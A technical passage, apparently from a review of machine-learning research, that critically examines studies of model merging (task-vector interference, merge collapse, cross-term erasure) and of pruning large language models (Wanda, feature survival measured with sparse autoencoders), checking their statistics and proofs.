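TIES is meant for updates that disagree, but Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* that agreement can be just as harmful. If several fine-tuned models have learned the same thing, adding their task vectors counts it several times and makes the merged update too strong in a few shared directions. They call this spectral over-accumulation. It corresponds to the reading of 1.25 in the first row of the table, or 2 when the updates are identical.

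Their correction starts with the merged update's singular value decomposition. For each output direction r, it finds the row vector aᵢ that describes how task i's update responds along r to any input. Under plain addition, the merged update amplifies task i's response by

sᵢ = 1 + Σ (aⱼ·aᵢ)/|aᵢ|²,

where the sum runs over the other tasks j. This has the same form as the rank-one result, a correct value of 1 plus cross-terms. The method then divides the singular value for direction r by the average sᵢ, after raising very small values of sᵢ to a minimum. If three tasks respond identically along r, each sᵢ is 3, and the correction restores the strength of a single update.

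Li and colleagues applied it after several merging methods, using the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The separate models averaged 90.5% on eight tasks and 87.3% on fourteen.

| Merging method | Eight tasks | With correction | Fourteen tasks | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | 68.9% | 81.9% | 46.4% | 63.1% |
| TIES | 72.6% | 80.0% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| DARE | 65.8% | 80.7% | 63.9% | 71.7% |
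| Task Singular Vectors | 84.0% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 76.8% |

On eight tasks, the correction improves plain addition by 13 points but Task Singular Vectors by less than one. This is consistent with the rank-one example, where separating the directions had already removed the double counting. On the language model Llama-2-7B, the correction raised plain addition's score on grade-school mathematics from 46.1% to 52.2%.

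Measuring overlap along the merged update's input directions instead of its output directions lowered plain addition's score on the eight image tasks to 64.9%. The correction changes only the strengths of directions, so it cannot remove stray signals. The double counting it corrects often comes from reuse, so it would occur even if all the model's features were perpendicular.

### Preserving each model's outputs

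In *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging*, Qiu, Wu and Yao (2025) aim to preserve the features that later layers use. They split each task's update into pieces by singular value decomposition and give each piece its own weight in the merged sum. They choose the weights so that, for each piece, the merged update maps the input direction v to an output with the original strength σ along u. These conditions form a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain the same products of input and output overlaps as the rank-one formula.

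In the example with both overlaps equal to 0.5, each update gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and both readings return to 1. With overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5, the weights are 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The weights also change the stray signal along u_B, to 0.4 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Qiu and colleagues accept this remaining signal because requiring every output to match exactly would generally produce more equations than the merged matrix can satisfy.

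One study used a new method to merge three versions of Llama-2-7B, specialised in Chinese, mathematics and code. The merged model averaged 37.8% across the three tests, compared with 35.1% for the best earlier method tested and 30.4% for adding task vectors. It scored 63.0% in mathematics, close to the mathematics model's 65.6%. On eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, the new method beat the best earlier one by 1.1 points.

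The "features" in this method are singular vectors of weight changes. The decomposition makes them perpendicular within each update, and they need not match any property that the model represents. "Superpose" in the title has its ordinary meaning of adding things together.

### A method that blames superposition

In *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (August 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute the interference to superposition. They argue that task vectors are mixtures of overlapping capability directions, which neither pruning weights nor making directions perpendicular can fully separate. Their method encodes task vectors with a sparse autoencoder, averages the dictionary features that the tasks share, adds the remaining features, and decodes the result into weights. To save computing time, they do this only for the 16 of 197 candidate layers where small random changes affect the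 loss most, and merge the rest by addition.

The hardest test merged four versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for mathematics, general knowledge, code and safety. The method averaged 36.48 over seven scores, compared with 33.70 for the best baseline, DELLA, which drops changes at random but is more likely to keep large ones. The difference is 2.78 points, which the paper reports as 2.78%.

All of that gain comes from the safety score, where the new method got 50.55 and DELLA got 22.00. DELLA has the higher average on the other six scores, 35.7 to 34.1. Four of the seven scores in the overall average measure general knowledge. If the four tasks were weighted equally, TIES would be the strongest baseline, about one point behind the new method.

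An ablation is more informative about the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues replaced the sparse autoencoder with a random projection, which has no learned features, and kept the rest of the procedure. The average fell only from 31.56 to 31.01. In a related test with the autoencoder's default settings, scores had a standard deviation of about one point between runs, so this difference could be noise. Choosing the layers at random instead lowered the average by 3.9 points. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from the choice of layers, and there was little sign that learned features mattered.

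Zhang and colleagues also found that a typical pair of tasks shared 34% of their active entries in the original task vectors but only 10% in the autoencoder's codes. Sparsity accounts for most of this drop. Each code uses 8.3% of the dictionary, so two codes chosen at random would share about 8.3% of their active entries.

Even a large and reliable gain would not show why a merging method works. The sign election in TIES and the correction for over-accumulation are based on nearly opposite explanations of what goes wrong, yet both improved on plain addition in the same eight-task test. Methods can also help by changing the overall size of the merged update or by protecting sensitive layers.

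### Overlapping updates and overlapping features

Superposition concerns the activations of a single model, whereas merging collisions depend on the overlap between two sets of weight changes. The theory in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* connects them by assuming that activations change almost linearly with the weights and that each activation feature has a direction in weight space that produces it. Under those assumptions, overlap between features carries over to task vectors. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this happens in the models they merged.

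Overlap between two tasks' activations is a plausible cause of overlap between their weight updates. Under plain gradient descent, every change to a linear layer's weights is a sum of terms, each an output error multiplied by an input. The input directions of an update are therefore combinations of the activations the layer received during fine-tuning, so tasks with overlapping activations can easily produce overlapping updates.

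But activations can overlap without any superposition. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be perpendicular features, where f₃ means that the text is in English. Suppose that task A's inputs contain f₁ and f₃ in equal strength, and task B's contain f₂ and f₃. The two input directions are then (f₁ + f₃)/√2 and (f₂ + f₃)/√2, which have an overlap of 0.5 because they share f₃. In a model with superposition, f₁ and f₂ might themselves have an overlap of 0.5, and inputs containing only f₁ would then overlap by the same amount with inputs containing only f₂. Both cases lead to the same readings of 1.25 or 0.75.

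Superposition does not guarantee a collision either. Two overlapping features cause no collision in a layer if fine-tuning leaves the weights that read them unchanged, or if each update reads along a direction perpendicular to the other task's inputs.

Distinguishing these cases requires estimating the base model's features in activation space and checking which of them each task's inputs contain. Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder cannot do this because they trained it on task vectors. Its dictionary describes recurring patterns in weight changes, and a pattern common to two tasks could come from one shared feature or from two overlapping features.

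## Does interference explain why merged models fail?

Some merges lower each task's score by only a few points, while others destroy an ability. Cao and colleagues call the destructive outcome merging collapse and measure it by the share of its score that a task loses. The averaged Qwen2.5-7B lost 75% of its score on WNLI, the pronoun test.

Collisions between updates, like those in the rank-one example, could cause such a loss. But a merge can also fail because it keeps too little of an update, or because the combined updates move the model too far from the base model.

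### Tasks that fail under every method

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. They merged the eight copies of each model in five ways: plain averaging, adding task vectors, TIES, DARE, and SLERP, which interpolates between models along an arc instead of a straight line. These are some of the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

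| Task | Separate model | Averaging | Adding task vectors | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 78.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 88.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 55.4% | 31.6% | 73.3% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 94.4% |

All the merged models do badly on WNLI, and all except those merged with DARE still do well on sentiment classification. A model that had lost the ability to do a task would guess, and would get about half of the two-choice questions right, so scores of 19.7% and 0% suggest a systematic error, perhaps answers in another task's format. The identical QQP scores suggest that the merged models gave the same answer to nearly every question.

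Across all the GLUE merges, the loss differed significantly between tasks (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶) but not between methods (p = 0.575). However, the test for methods counts all the variation between tasks as noise, so it can miss real differences between methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, DARE lost 62.6% on average, compared with 17.0% for adding task vectors. The safer conclusion is that some tasks do badly whatever the method, and that a bad method can make the loss worse.

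The pattern extends beyond GLUE. Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight updates, drawn from a pool of 64 ready-made LoRA updates for the model Mistral-7B. A LoRA update changes each weight matrix only by a sum of a few rank-one matrices. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group kept every task's loss within 10%.

### Distances between hidden states

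To find out what makes tasks incompatible, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the GLUE copies of Qwen2.5-3B. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between task vectors and one measure of how differently the two models represent the same text. They calculated this last measure by running both models on five examples from every task and averaging the distance between their last-layer hidden states. They report each correlation only as a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong.

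| Measure | Averaging | Adding task vectors | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difference in weight changes | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.834 | 0.085 |
| Share of weights with opposite signs | 0.460 | 0.659 | 0.379 | 0.882 | 0.408 |
| Relative difference where signs conflict | 0.170 | 0.235 | 0.170 | 0.979 | 0.156 |
| Cosine similarity of task vectors | 0.459 | 0.296 | 0.262 | 0.635 | 0.444 |
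| Hidden-state similarity | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.145 | 0.001 |

With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 implies an absolute correlation of about 0.59, and 0.085 implies about 0.33. Hidden states therefore predict the losses better, but these data do not rule out a moderate relation with parameter conflict. The 28 pairs also involve only eight models, so they aren't independent.

For merges of eight models, Cao and colleagues gave each task a difficulty score, the reciprocal of its average hidden-state similarity to the other seven. WNLI scored 4.89 and the other GLUE tasks scored between 1.47 and 2.51. The score correlated significantly with the performance lost in merging in all four groups they tested, but individual extreme tasks may account for much of the correlation. In one LoRA group, a task with a score of 8.15 lost 76% of its performance under averaging. Among the other seven tasks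 in that group, one scoring 1.94 lost 40%, while one scoring 2.78 lost only 9%.

They also used the score to choose replacements for the worst task in one group. The largest loss under TIES fell from 70.8% to 17.8% with one replacement and to 19.1% with another. Replacing the worst task would often help even if the new task were chosen at random, so a random replacement would have been a useful control.

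Hidden states can be far apart even when two tasks don't compete for the same directions. If fine-tuning on one task moves a model far from the base, its hidden states will be far from those of every other copy, as WNLI's are. Plain averaging of eight models also divides each task vector by eight, so a task that needs a large change may fail because the merge keeps too little of its update, even without interference from the other tasks.

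### A bound in the wrong direction

Cao and colleagues support the hidden-state account with a theorem. Let Δ² be the mean squared distance between the hidden states of the two models that are furthest apart, and let d be the number of dimensions in a hidden state. Let D be the mean squared distance from the merged model to whichever original model it matches worst. Their introduction presents

Δ² · d/(2(d + 1))

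as a minimum, so that no weighted average of the models can make D smaller. The theorem itself gives the opposite: some weighted average makes D this small or smaller.

The formula comes from Jung's theorem, which states that every set of diameter Δ in d dimensions fits inside a ball of radius Δ√(d/(2(d + 1))) (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Jung theorem*). The square of this radius is the most that any such set can require, and many sets need less. Two points at distance Δ fit inside a ball of radius Δ/2 in any number of dimensions, so D can be Δ²/4. For two models with 4,096-dimensional states, the formula gives almost Δ²/2, nearly twice what they need.

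The correct lower bound follows from the triangle inequality. Whatever the merged model's states are, they must be at least Δ/2 away from those of one of the two models that are furthest apart, so D is at least Δ²/4. The theorem includes this bound but also states that Δ²/4 is the smallest attainable value, which is true for two models but not in general. For three models at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the smallest attainable value is Δ²/3.

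The proof of the upper limit also has a gap, because it finds the best centre separately for each input, whereas a merge must use the same weights for all inputs. Treating each model's hidden states on all inputs as a single point fixes this. N models then give N points, which span at most N − 1 dimensions, so N − 1 replaces d in the formula. For eight models, the best weighted average then has a D between 0.25Δ² and about 0.44Δ².

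A plain average can do much worse. If seven of the eight models have the same hidden states and the eighth is at distance Δ, the average is 7Δ/8 away from the eighth, so D is about 0.77Δ². The plain average is therefore not optimal, contrary to the paper's proof.

With these corrections, the relation between Δ and the distance from the original models is valid, but it does not explain collapse. The upper limit assumes that every weighted average of the models has a low training loss, so it does not apply when merging has failed. It also assumes that hidden states change linearly with the weights, which a low loss does not guarantee. The lower limit needs neither assumption, but it applies to any single model, including one trained jointly on all the tasks. Joint training often succeeds, so a model can be far from the specialists' hidden states and still do their tasks well. Performance depends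 on whether the difference in hidden states affects directions that the task uses, which Δ does not measure.

### Isolating the cross-term

Hidden-state distances combine all the changes that fine-tuning makes. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, isolated one part of them, the cross-term, by running each prompt through four versions of a model. These were the base model, the base with task A's update, the base with task B's update, and the merge with both. If h₀, h_A, h_B and h_AB are the residual stream at the same layer in the four runs, the cross-term is

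I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀.

It is zero if the merged model's state is simply the base state plus the change that each update makes alone.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA updates for six tasks, including code, mathematics and safety. Each layer passes on the cross-term it receives and adds some of its own. Zhu separated the inherited part from the new part by running each layer on both the additive state h_A + h_B − h₀ and the actual state. About 69% of the cross-term leaving a layer came from earlier layers. In the second half of the network, each layer also enlarged the inherited part by about 8%, enough to double it over nine layers.

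Zhu then erased the cross-term by subtracting I from the merged model's residual stream at one layer and continuing the run. After erasure at layer 3 or 8, the cross-term grew back to at least 99% of its original size by the end of the network, in almost the same direction. It returned to 94% after erasure at layer 14 and 84% after erasure at layer 20. The cross-term regrows because the later layers still contain both updates and create it again. Unlike the self-repair that can follow an ablation, this regrowth does not restore the model's earlier state.

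To measure the effect on the output, Zhu compared the merged model's probabilities for the next token with an additive prediction, made by combining the token scores from the other three runs. The measure of output interference is

R = (distance from the merged model's probabilities to the additive prediction) / (distance from the merged model's probabilities to the base model's).

For the merge of code and safety, erasing the cross-term reduced R by about 19% on average across five layers. Nearly all of the reduction came from the later layers. Erasure had almost no effect on R at layers 3 and 8 but reduced it by 56% at layer 25. Shifts of the same size in other directions increased R, so the reduction depended on removing the cross-term itself. For the merge of code and mathematics, erasure reduced R by almost nothing.

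R is hard to interpret because its denominator can change too. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) found that R was 6.9 percentage points higher for code and safety than for code and mathematics on plain code prompts. The gap fell to 0.3 points when they put the same prompts into the instruction template used for fine-tuning. They traced the fall to the denominator, because the template made the merged model's predictions differ about 13 times as much from the base model's, while the absolute interaction did not shrink. A low R may therefore mean only that the updates have a large effect of another kind.

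### Erasing the cross-term doesn't repair collapse

Merging two tasks at a coefficient of 1 did little harm in these models, so Zhu could not use those merges to test whether the cross-term causes collapse. Zhu instead added all six updates to Qwen2.5-1.5B with a coefficient of 1.5, and the average code score fell from about 0.91 to 0.42. Erasing the entire cross-term at the last layer tested left the score exactly the same for all three training seeds, although the cross-term was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector.

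That intervention changed only the last position of the prompt, so the cross-term could form again as the model wrote its answer. In a follow-up, Zhu held the residual stream at the additive state at every position in the prompt and the answer. Code scores then ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. One seed improved and two got worse, but all stayed far below the separate models. In a Qwen2.5-7B merge of three tasks at a coefficient of 2, erasure at the last prompt position recovered at most 4% of the loss.

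Erasure at layer 8 recovered about 30% of the loss in two seeds but made the third worse. Moving the stream a quarter of the way to the additive state at every position raised the code score in all three seeds, though it also made the code model's own answers less probable. Zhu does not explain this result. Removing the cross-term completely did not repair the collapse in either model, but it may still play a partial role in some settings.

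Zhu also tested whether measures of interference rank merging methods correctly. The table gives averages for the six-task merge. "Trimming only" applies just the first of TIES's three steps.

| Method | Code score | Distance from the separate models' states | Relative cross-term in the states | Output interference, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 26.7 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 31.2 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
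| Adding task vectors | 0.42 | 38.1 | 2.33 | 0.64 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 44.7 | 2.37 | 0.68 |

Of the four merging methods, TIES had the most output interference but the best score. When Zhu used the same additive prediction for all four, their R values within a seed differed by at most 0.015, too little to rank them. Both measures of the internal state ranked the methods correctly. In the 7B model, they also ranked them correctly on mathematics and programming tests, in the one seed of three that met the criterion for collapse.

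The distance from the separate models' states is close to D in Cao and colleagues' theorem. The other internal measure is built from the cross-term, which shows that a quantity can track the damage without causing it. Ranking only four methods perfectly is also weak statistical evidence, since a random order would be right 1 time in 24.

All these updates used LoRA with rank 16, and results could differ when fine-tuning changes every weight freely. Zhu studied three models, including Llama-3.2-1B, but tested collapse only in the two Qwen models. With three seeds, there is a 1 in 8 probability that an effect would go in the predicted direction every time by chance. The conclusion is more credible because erasure failed in two quite different merges and Zhu had set the criteria for success beforehand.

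### The size of the updates

If the cross-term doesn't cause the damage, the most obvious candidate is the changes that each update makes separately. Zhu found that the size of these changes matters. With six tasks, the code score fell by an average of 0.12 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.49 at 1.5.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a similar relation across 22 merges from four model families. Seven fell more than 10 points below the base model on a set of six tests or became very poor at predicting text, and the other fifteen stayed near the base model or improved on it. For each weight, they calculated the variance of the task vectors, which is large when the models change the weight by different amounts. From the average variance V, the number of models K and the coefficient c applied to the average task vector, they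 computed the score

c√(V/K).

Five of the seven destructive merges exceeded a threshold on this score, and none of the harmless ones did. Lee and colleagues fixed the threshold, then predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before testing them. Thirteen of these merges were among the 22, and twelve of the fourteen predictions were right. Sign disagreement, which TIES aims to resolve, tended to be greater in the harmless merges.

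This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that parameter measures predict little, but all four of their measures are ratios, fractions or cosines, which would stay the same if both task vectors doubled. They therefore can't be used to tell whether an update was too large. The variance used by Lee and colleagues does depend on size. In their data, the total size of the task vectors and the size of their average predicted collapse about as well as the variance did, so the variance's correlation with collapse doesn't by itself show that disagreement between models is the cause.

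One of their two wrong predictions was for a merge of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and its instruction-tuned version, which added half the average of the two task vectors to the general base model. The task vectors were so similar that the score was only a tenth of the threshold, yet performance fell from the base model's 68.1% to 39.3%. Coder itself scores about 65%, so going roughly halfway from one working model to another was evidently enough to cause the drop. Conflict between two different tasks can hardly explain this. A mismatch with the base model's attention heads may have contributed, because the merge covered only the MLP weights.

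Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of training while keeping the tasks the same. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the two did no harm. They then trained both for up to a billion more tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy improved in its own domain, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model. Compatibility therefore depends on both the tasks and how far training has moved the models.

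Shrinking the merged update prevents collapse, but the merged model then gains almost nothing from the specialist models. A merge of mathematics and code models scored 49.5% on the six tests, compared with 68.0% for the base model. When Lee and colleagues shrank the update to 2.2% of its length, the merge scored 68.1%. On a set of programming problems, however, it scored 62.2%, slightly below the base model's 62.8%.

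### Interference without a cross-term

The failure to repair collapse by erasing the cross-term may look like proof that interference isn't the cause. The definitions don't support that conclusion. Take a single linear layer with weights W, updates A and B, and an input x from task A. The four runs give

Wx, (W + A)x, (W + B)x and (W + A + B)x.

The cross-term, (W + A + B)x − (W + A)x − (W + B)x + Wx, is zero for any A and B. But the merged layer still adds Bx to its output, which can corrupt the output for task A. In the rank-one example where only the inputs overlapped, half of task B's signal appeared on task A's input even though the cross-term was zero.

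Nonlinearity can turn the same collision into a cross-term. Suppose, on an input from task A, task A's update adds 1 to a reading and task B's adds −0.5, starting from a base value of 0. In the merged model, a linear component gets 0.5 instead of 1, but its cross-term is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0. A neuron that outputs the excess over a threshold of 0.4 gives 0 in the base model, 0.6 with task A's update, 0 with task B's and 0.1 with both. Its cross-term is 0.1 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = −0.5, and erasing it restores the correct output of 0.6.

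Zhu's experiments are therefore evidence against collisions like the one in the neuron example being the main cause of collapse, at least in the merges tested. They don't rule out linear interference, because erasing the cross-term leaves the additive state h_A + h_B − h₀, which contains the whole change that task B's update makes on task A's prompts. That change still counts as interference if it reaches task A's circuit through shared dimensions.

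This argument shows only that interference remains possible. The changes from the other tasks could also do harm because they are large, for example by moving the residual stream outside the range that later layers can handle. The merge of Coder with its instruction-tuned version suggests that a large change can damage a model even when no tasks compete.

*One Model to Translate Them All? (2026)*, a study of merged translation models, gives more direct evidence about features. It reports that merging suppressed language-specific features used for writing, especially in the upper layers, and that failures were worse when the models translated into different languages. These results are consistent with interference between features, but without an intervention they don't show that overlapping directions caused the suppression.

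A direct test would start by estimating, in the base model, the feature directions that task A's circuit reads, and confirming by intervention that the task depends on them. Researchers would then run task A's prompts with only task B's update added, and split the resulting change in activations, h_B − h₀, into the part along those directions and the rest. In a collapsed merge, they would remove the part along task A's directions at every position and in every later layer, since a correction made once might not last.

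If shared directions cause the collapse, removing the part of task B's change that lies in those directions should restore performance on task A, while removing an equally large part in other directions should not. If replacing task B's change with a random one of the same size did as much damage, size alone could explain the failure. Even if removing the shared part restored performance on task A, researchers would still have to find out whether both tasks use the same feature there or different features whose directions overlap.

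## What does pruning damage when weights serve several features?

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller or faster. A pruned model would probably lose some ability even if each weight served only one feature, so damage alone isn't evidence that features share weights. Sharing could still make the damage worse or affect which abilities suffer.

### What one stored weight does

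Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight from coordinate j of the residual stream to neuron i, and let d be the direction of a feature, with coordinates d₁, d₂ and so on. When the feature is present at strength 1, it contributes

Wᵢ₁d₁ + Wᵢ₂d₂ + Wᵢ₃d₃ + …

to the neuron's input. Setting Wᵢⱼ to zero removes the term Wᵢⱼdⱼ, so it changes the neuron's response to every feature whose direction has a nonzero coordinate j. The effect is like that of deleting a neuron in the earlier two-neuron example, but it reaches only one reader.

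Removing one weight barely changes a neuron's reading of a feature whose direction spreads over thousands of coordinates, but pruning removes thousands of weights. Suppose a neuron in a 4,096-dimensional stream reads along the direction of feature a, and its weights follow a normal distribution. Feature a is active at strength 1, as are a hundred other features in random directions perpendicular to a. Before pruning, the neuron's reading of a is exactly 1. Removing the smaller half of the weights reduces a's contribution to 0.93 and adds a typical error of 0.04 from the other features. Removing a random half instead reduces a's contribution to 0.5 and adds a typical error of 0.08.

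Pruning therefore weakens a feature's own signal and creates interference between features that were perpendicular. In this example, the weakening is the larger effect and would occur even if no other feature were active.

### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. This works poorly in large language models, where a few coordinates of the activations can be about 100 times as large as the rest. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a neuron with two inputs to illustrate the problem. Suppose its weights are 0.2 and 0.5, and their respective inputs typically have sizes 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2, which changes the output by 2. Removing the 0.5 would have changed it by only 0.5.

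Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a small sample of text, the calibration data. It removes the lowest-scoring weights of each neuron and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT, an older and slower method, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. At 50% sparsity, meaning that half of the weights are zero, LLaMA-7B averaged 46.9% on seven tasks after magnitude pruning and 54.2% after Wanda, compared with 60.0% for the original.

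A useful weight can look unimportant if its input is rarely active in the calibration data. Suppose two inputs reach a neuron, each through a weight of 0.5. The first is 1 on every token, and the second is 5 on code tokens and 0 elsewhere. If code makes up 1% of the calibration tokens, the second input has a root-mean-square size of 0.5, half that of the first, so Wanda removes its weight first. On code, however, that weight contributes 2.5 to the neuron's input, while the other contributes only 0.5. The order of removal reverses once code exceeds 4% of the calibration tokens.

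Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input. If many features use the same input, that norm mainly reflects the strong and frequent ones, so a weight that matters only to a rare feature tends to get a low score. By this argument, pruning with Wanda should harm rare features more than frequent ones.

### Which features survive?

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found the opposite in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda to prune Gemma 3 1B to up to 60% sparsity, and Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to up to 50%. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream near the middle of each original (dense) model and each pruned one. They counted a dense model's feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

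At 30% sparsity, 52.1% of Gemma 3's features survived magnitude pruning and 66.9% survived Wanda. The rates for Gemma 2 were 21.3% and 79.4%. Wanda's advantage may come partly from how it groups weights for comparison, not only from how it scores them. The magnitude pruning used one threshold for the whole model, while Wanda compares weights within each neuron. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within each neuron improves magnitude pruning too.

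Borobia and colleagues also divided the dense model's features into fifths by how often they fire. The table shows the results at 30% sparsity, along with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better).

| Model and method | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | 76.0% | 14.6% | 64.2 | 333 |
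| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | 85.2% | 35.1% | 64.2 | 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude | 26.5% | 13.0% | 410 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda | 86.7% | 55.0% | 410 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda | 95.7% | 56.5% | 17.7 | 20.9 |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Four more nearly followed this pattern.

Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they carry generic information and occupy heavily shared weights. But they did not measure how much any feature shares its weights. Toy models of superposition also suggest the opposite, since the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained represented common features in separate directions and rare ones in overlapping directions. A fair test would compare features that fire equally often and check whether those with more heavily shared weights are less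 likely to survive pruning.

### Survival or a shared starting point?

A more serious problem is that only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched when Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds. Pruning the model appeared to change its features far less than changing the autoencoder's seed did. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that the survival rates reflect real effects of pruning.

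But the comparisons between models used seed 0 as the reference. If the dense and pruned models' autoencoders both started from seed 0, they began with the same random directions, and a dictionary entry that hardly moved during training would count as having survived pruning. This could also explain the survival advantage of rare features. Training changes an entry mainly through the inputs that activate it, so rarely active entries may stay closer to their starting points. Comparing dense and pruned dictionaries trained from different seeds would test this explanation.

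Other work shows that shared starting weights can matter. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained eight pairs of autoencoders on Pythia-70M and used matched features to transfer a map of feature connections from one run to another. The transfer reproduced 22% of the map when the runs had different starting weights, and 35% when they shared starting weights but saw the data in a different order.

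Agreement between seeds can be higher than 4%. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found 30% agreement for a large dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. Together, the unstable features still spanned similar subspaces in different runs, so a feature without a match may still be present but described differently.

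Several of the pruned models were also too damaged to provide much evidence about useful features. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the model had a perplexity of 34,020, yet 65.2% of its rarest features still counted as survivors. Wanda also gave Gemma 3 a higher perplexity than magnitude pruning at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity, contrary to the paper's statement that Wanda consistently did better. At 30%, more features survived Wanda despite the higher perplexity. Gemma 2's perplexity was high even before pruning, which Borobia and colleagues attribute partly to short passages of 256 tokens. The Llama result at 30% is more informative because that model still predicted text well.

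Borobia and colleagues found no link between a feature's survival and its importance. They deleted the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the change in the model's output. In the dense Gemma 3, the average changes were 0.695 and 0.696, and the two groups differed by at most 1.2% in every model. However, each deletion also replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed 37% of the variance in Gemma 3. If they compared the result with the untouched model's output, as their description suggests, every measurement includes this reconstruction error. The average feature is active on only 0.7% of tokens, so the error could easily hide any difference between the groups.

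Reusing the dense model's autoencoder avoids the matching problem. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, did this after using Wanda to prune half of the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The old autoencoders worked almost as well as ones trained on the pruned models, which suggests that many directions survive pruning. But an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when the model no longer works. A ready-made autoencoder left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained in a Gemma 3 model with a perplexity of 34,020.

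### Neurons that are hard to prune

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, came closer to testing whether sharing makes pruning more harmful. In each linear layer of Llama-3-8B's MLP blocks, they selected the 3% of neurons whose output distributions were furthest from a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Pruning only these neurons' weights harmed the model far more than pruning the weights of the same number of random neurons, or of neurons with the largest average weights. The model became much worse at general reasoning and mathematics, and collapsed once the selected neurons had lost at least 95% of their weights.

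Sawmya and colleagues then sorted the inputs into 16 groups and gave each group its own pruned copy of the neurons. This recovered much of the lost performance, and more for the selected neurons than for random ones. Perhaps a single small set of weights could not handle all the features, and splitting the inputs left each copy with fewer. But the 16 copies together also keep more of the original weights, because a weight is lost only if every copy drops it.

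The neurons that Sawmya and colleagues select and call entangled don't necessarily serve several features. A neuron can also separate similar inputs by responding strongly to one weak feature, so that two inputs differing only in that feature produce very different outputs. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) treats this kind of entanglement as distinct from superposition and finds that the neurons help distinguish syntax.

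*The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into pruning methods that preserve differences between outputs. These methods improved on Wanda and SparseGPT in Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. Measuring how much each input varies around its average worked almost as well as the simplest method, so that method's success doesn't depend on neurons serving several features.

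Sharing can also arise partly by chance. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks to compute whether the number of ones in certain parts of a string was odd or even. They then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one task. A little retraining partly restored another task in some networks but not in others, depending heavily on the random seed. In Llama-3.2-1B, after retraining on Python code, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. They found no separate set of Python neurons, although the retraining may have hidden some differences.

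### Which abilities suffer first?

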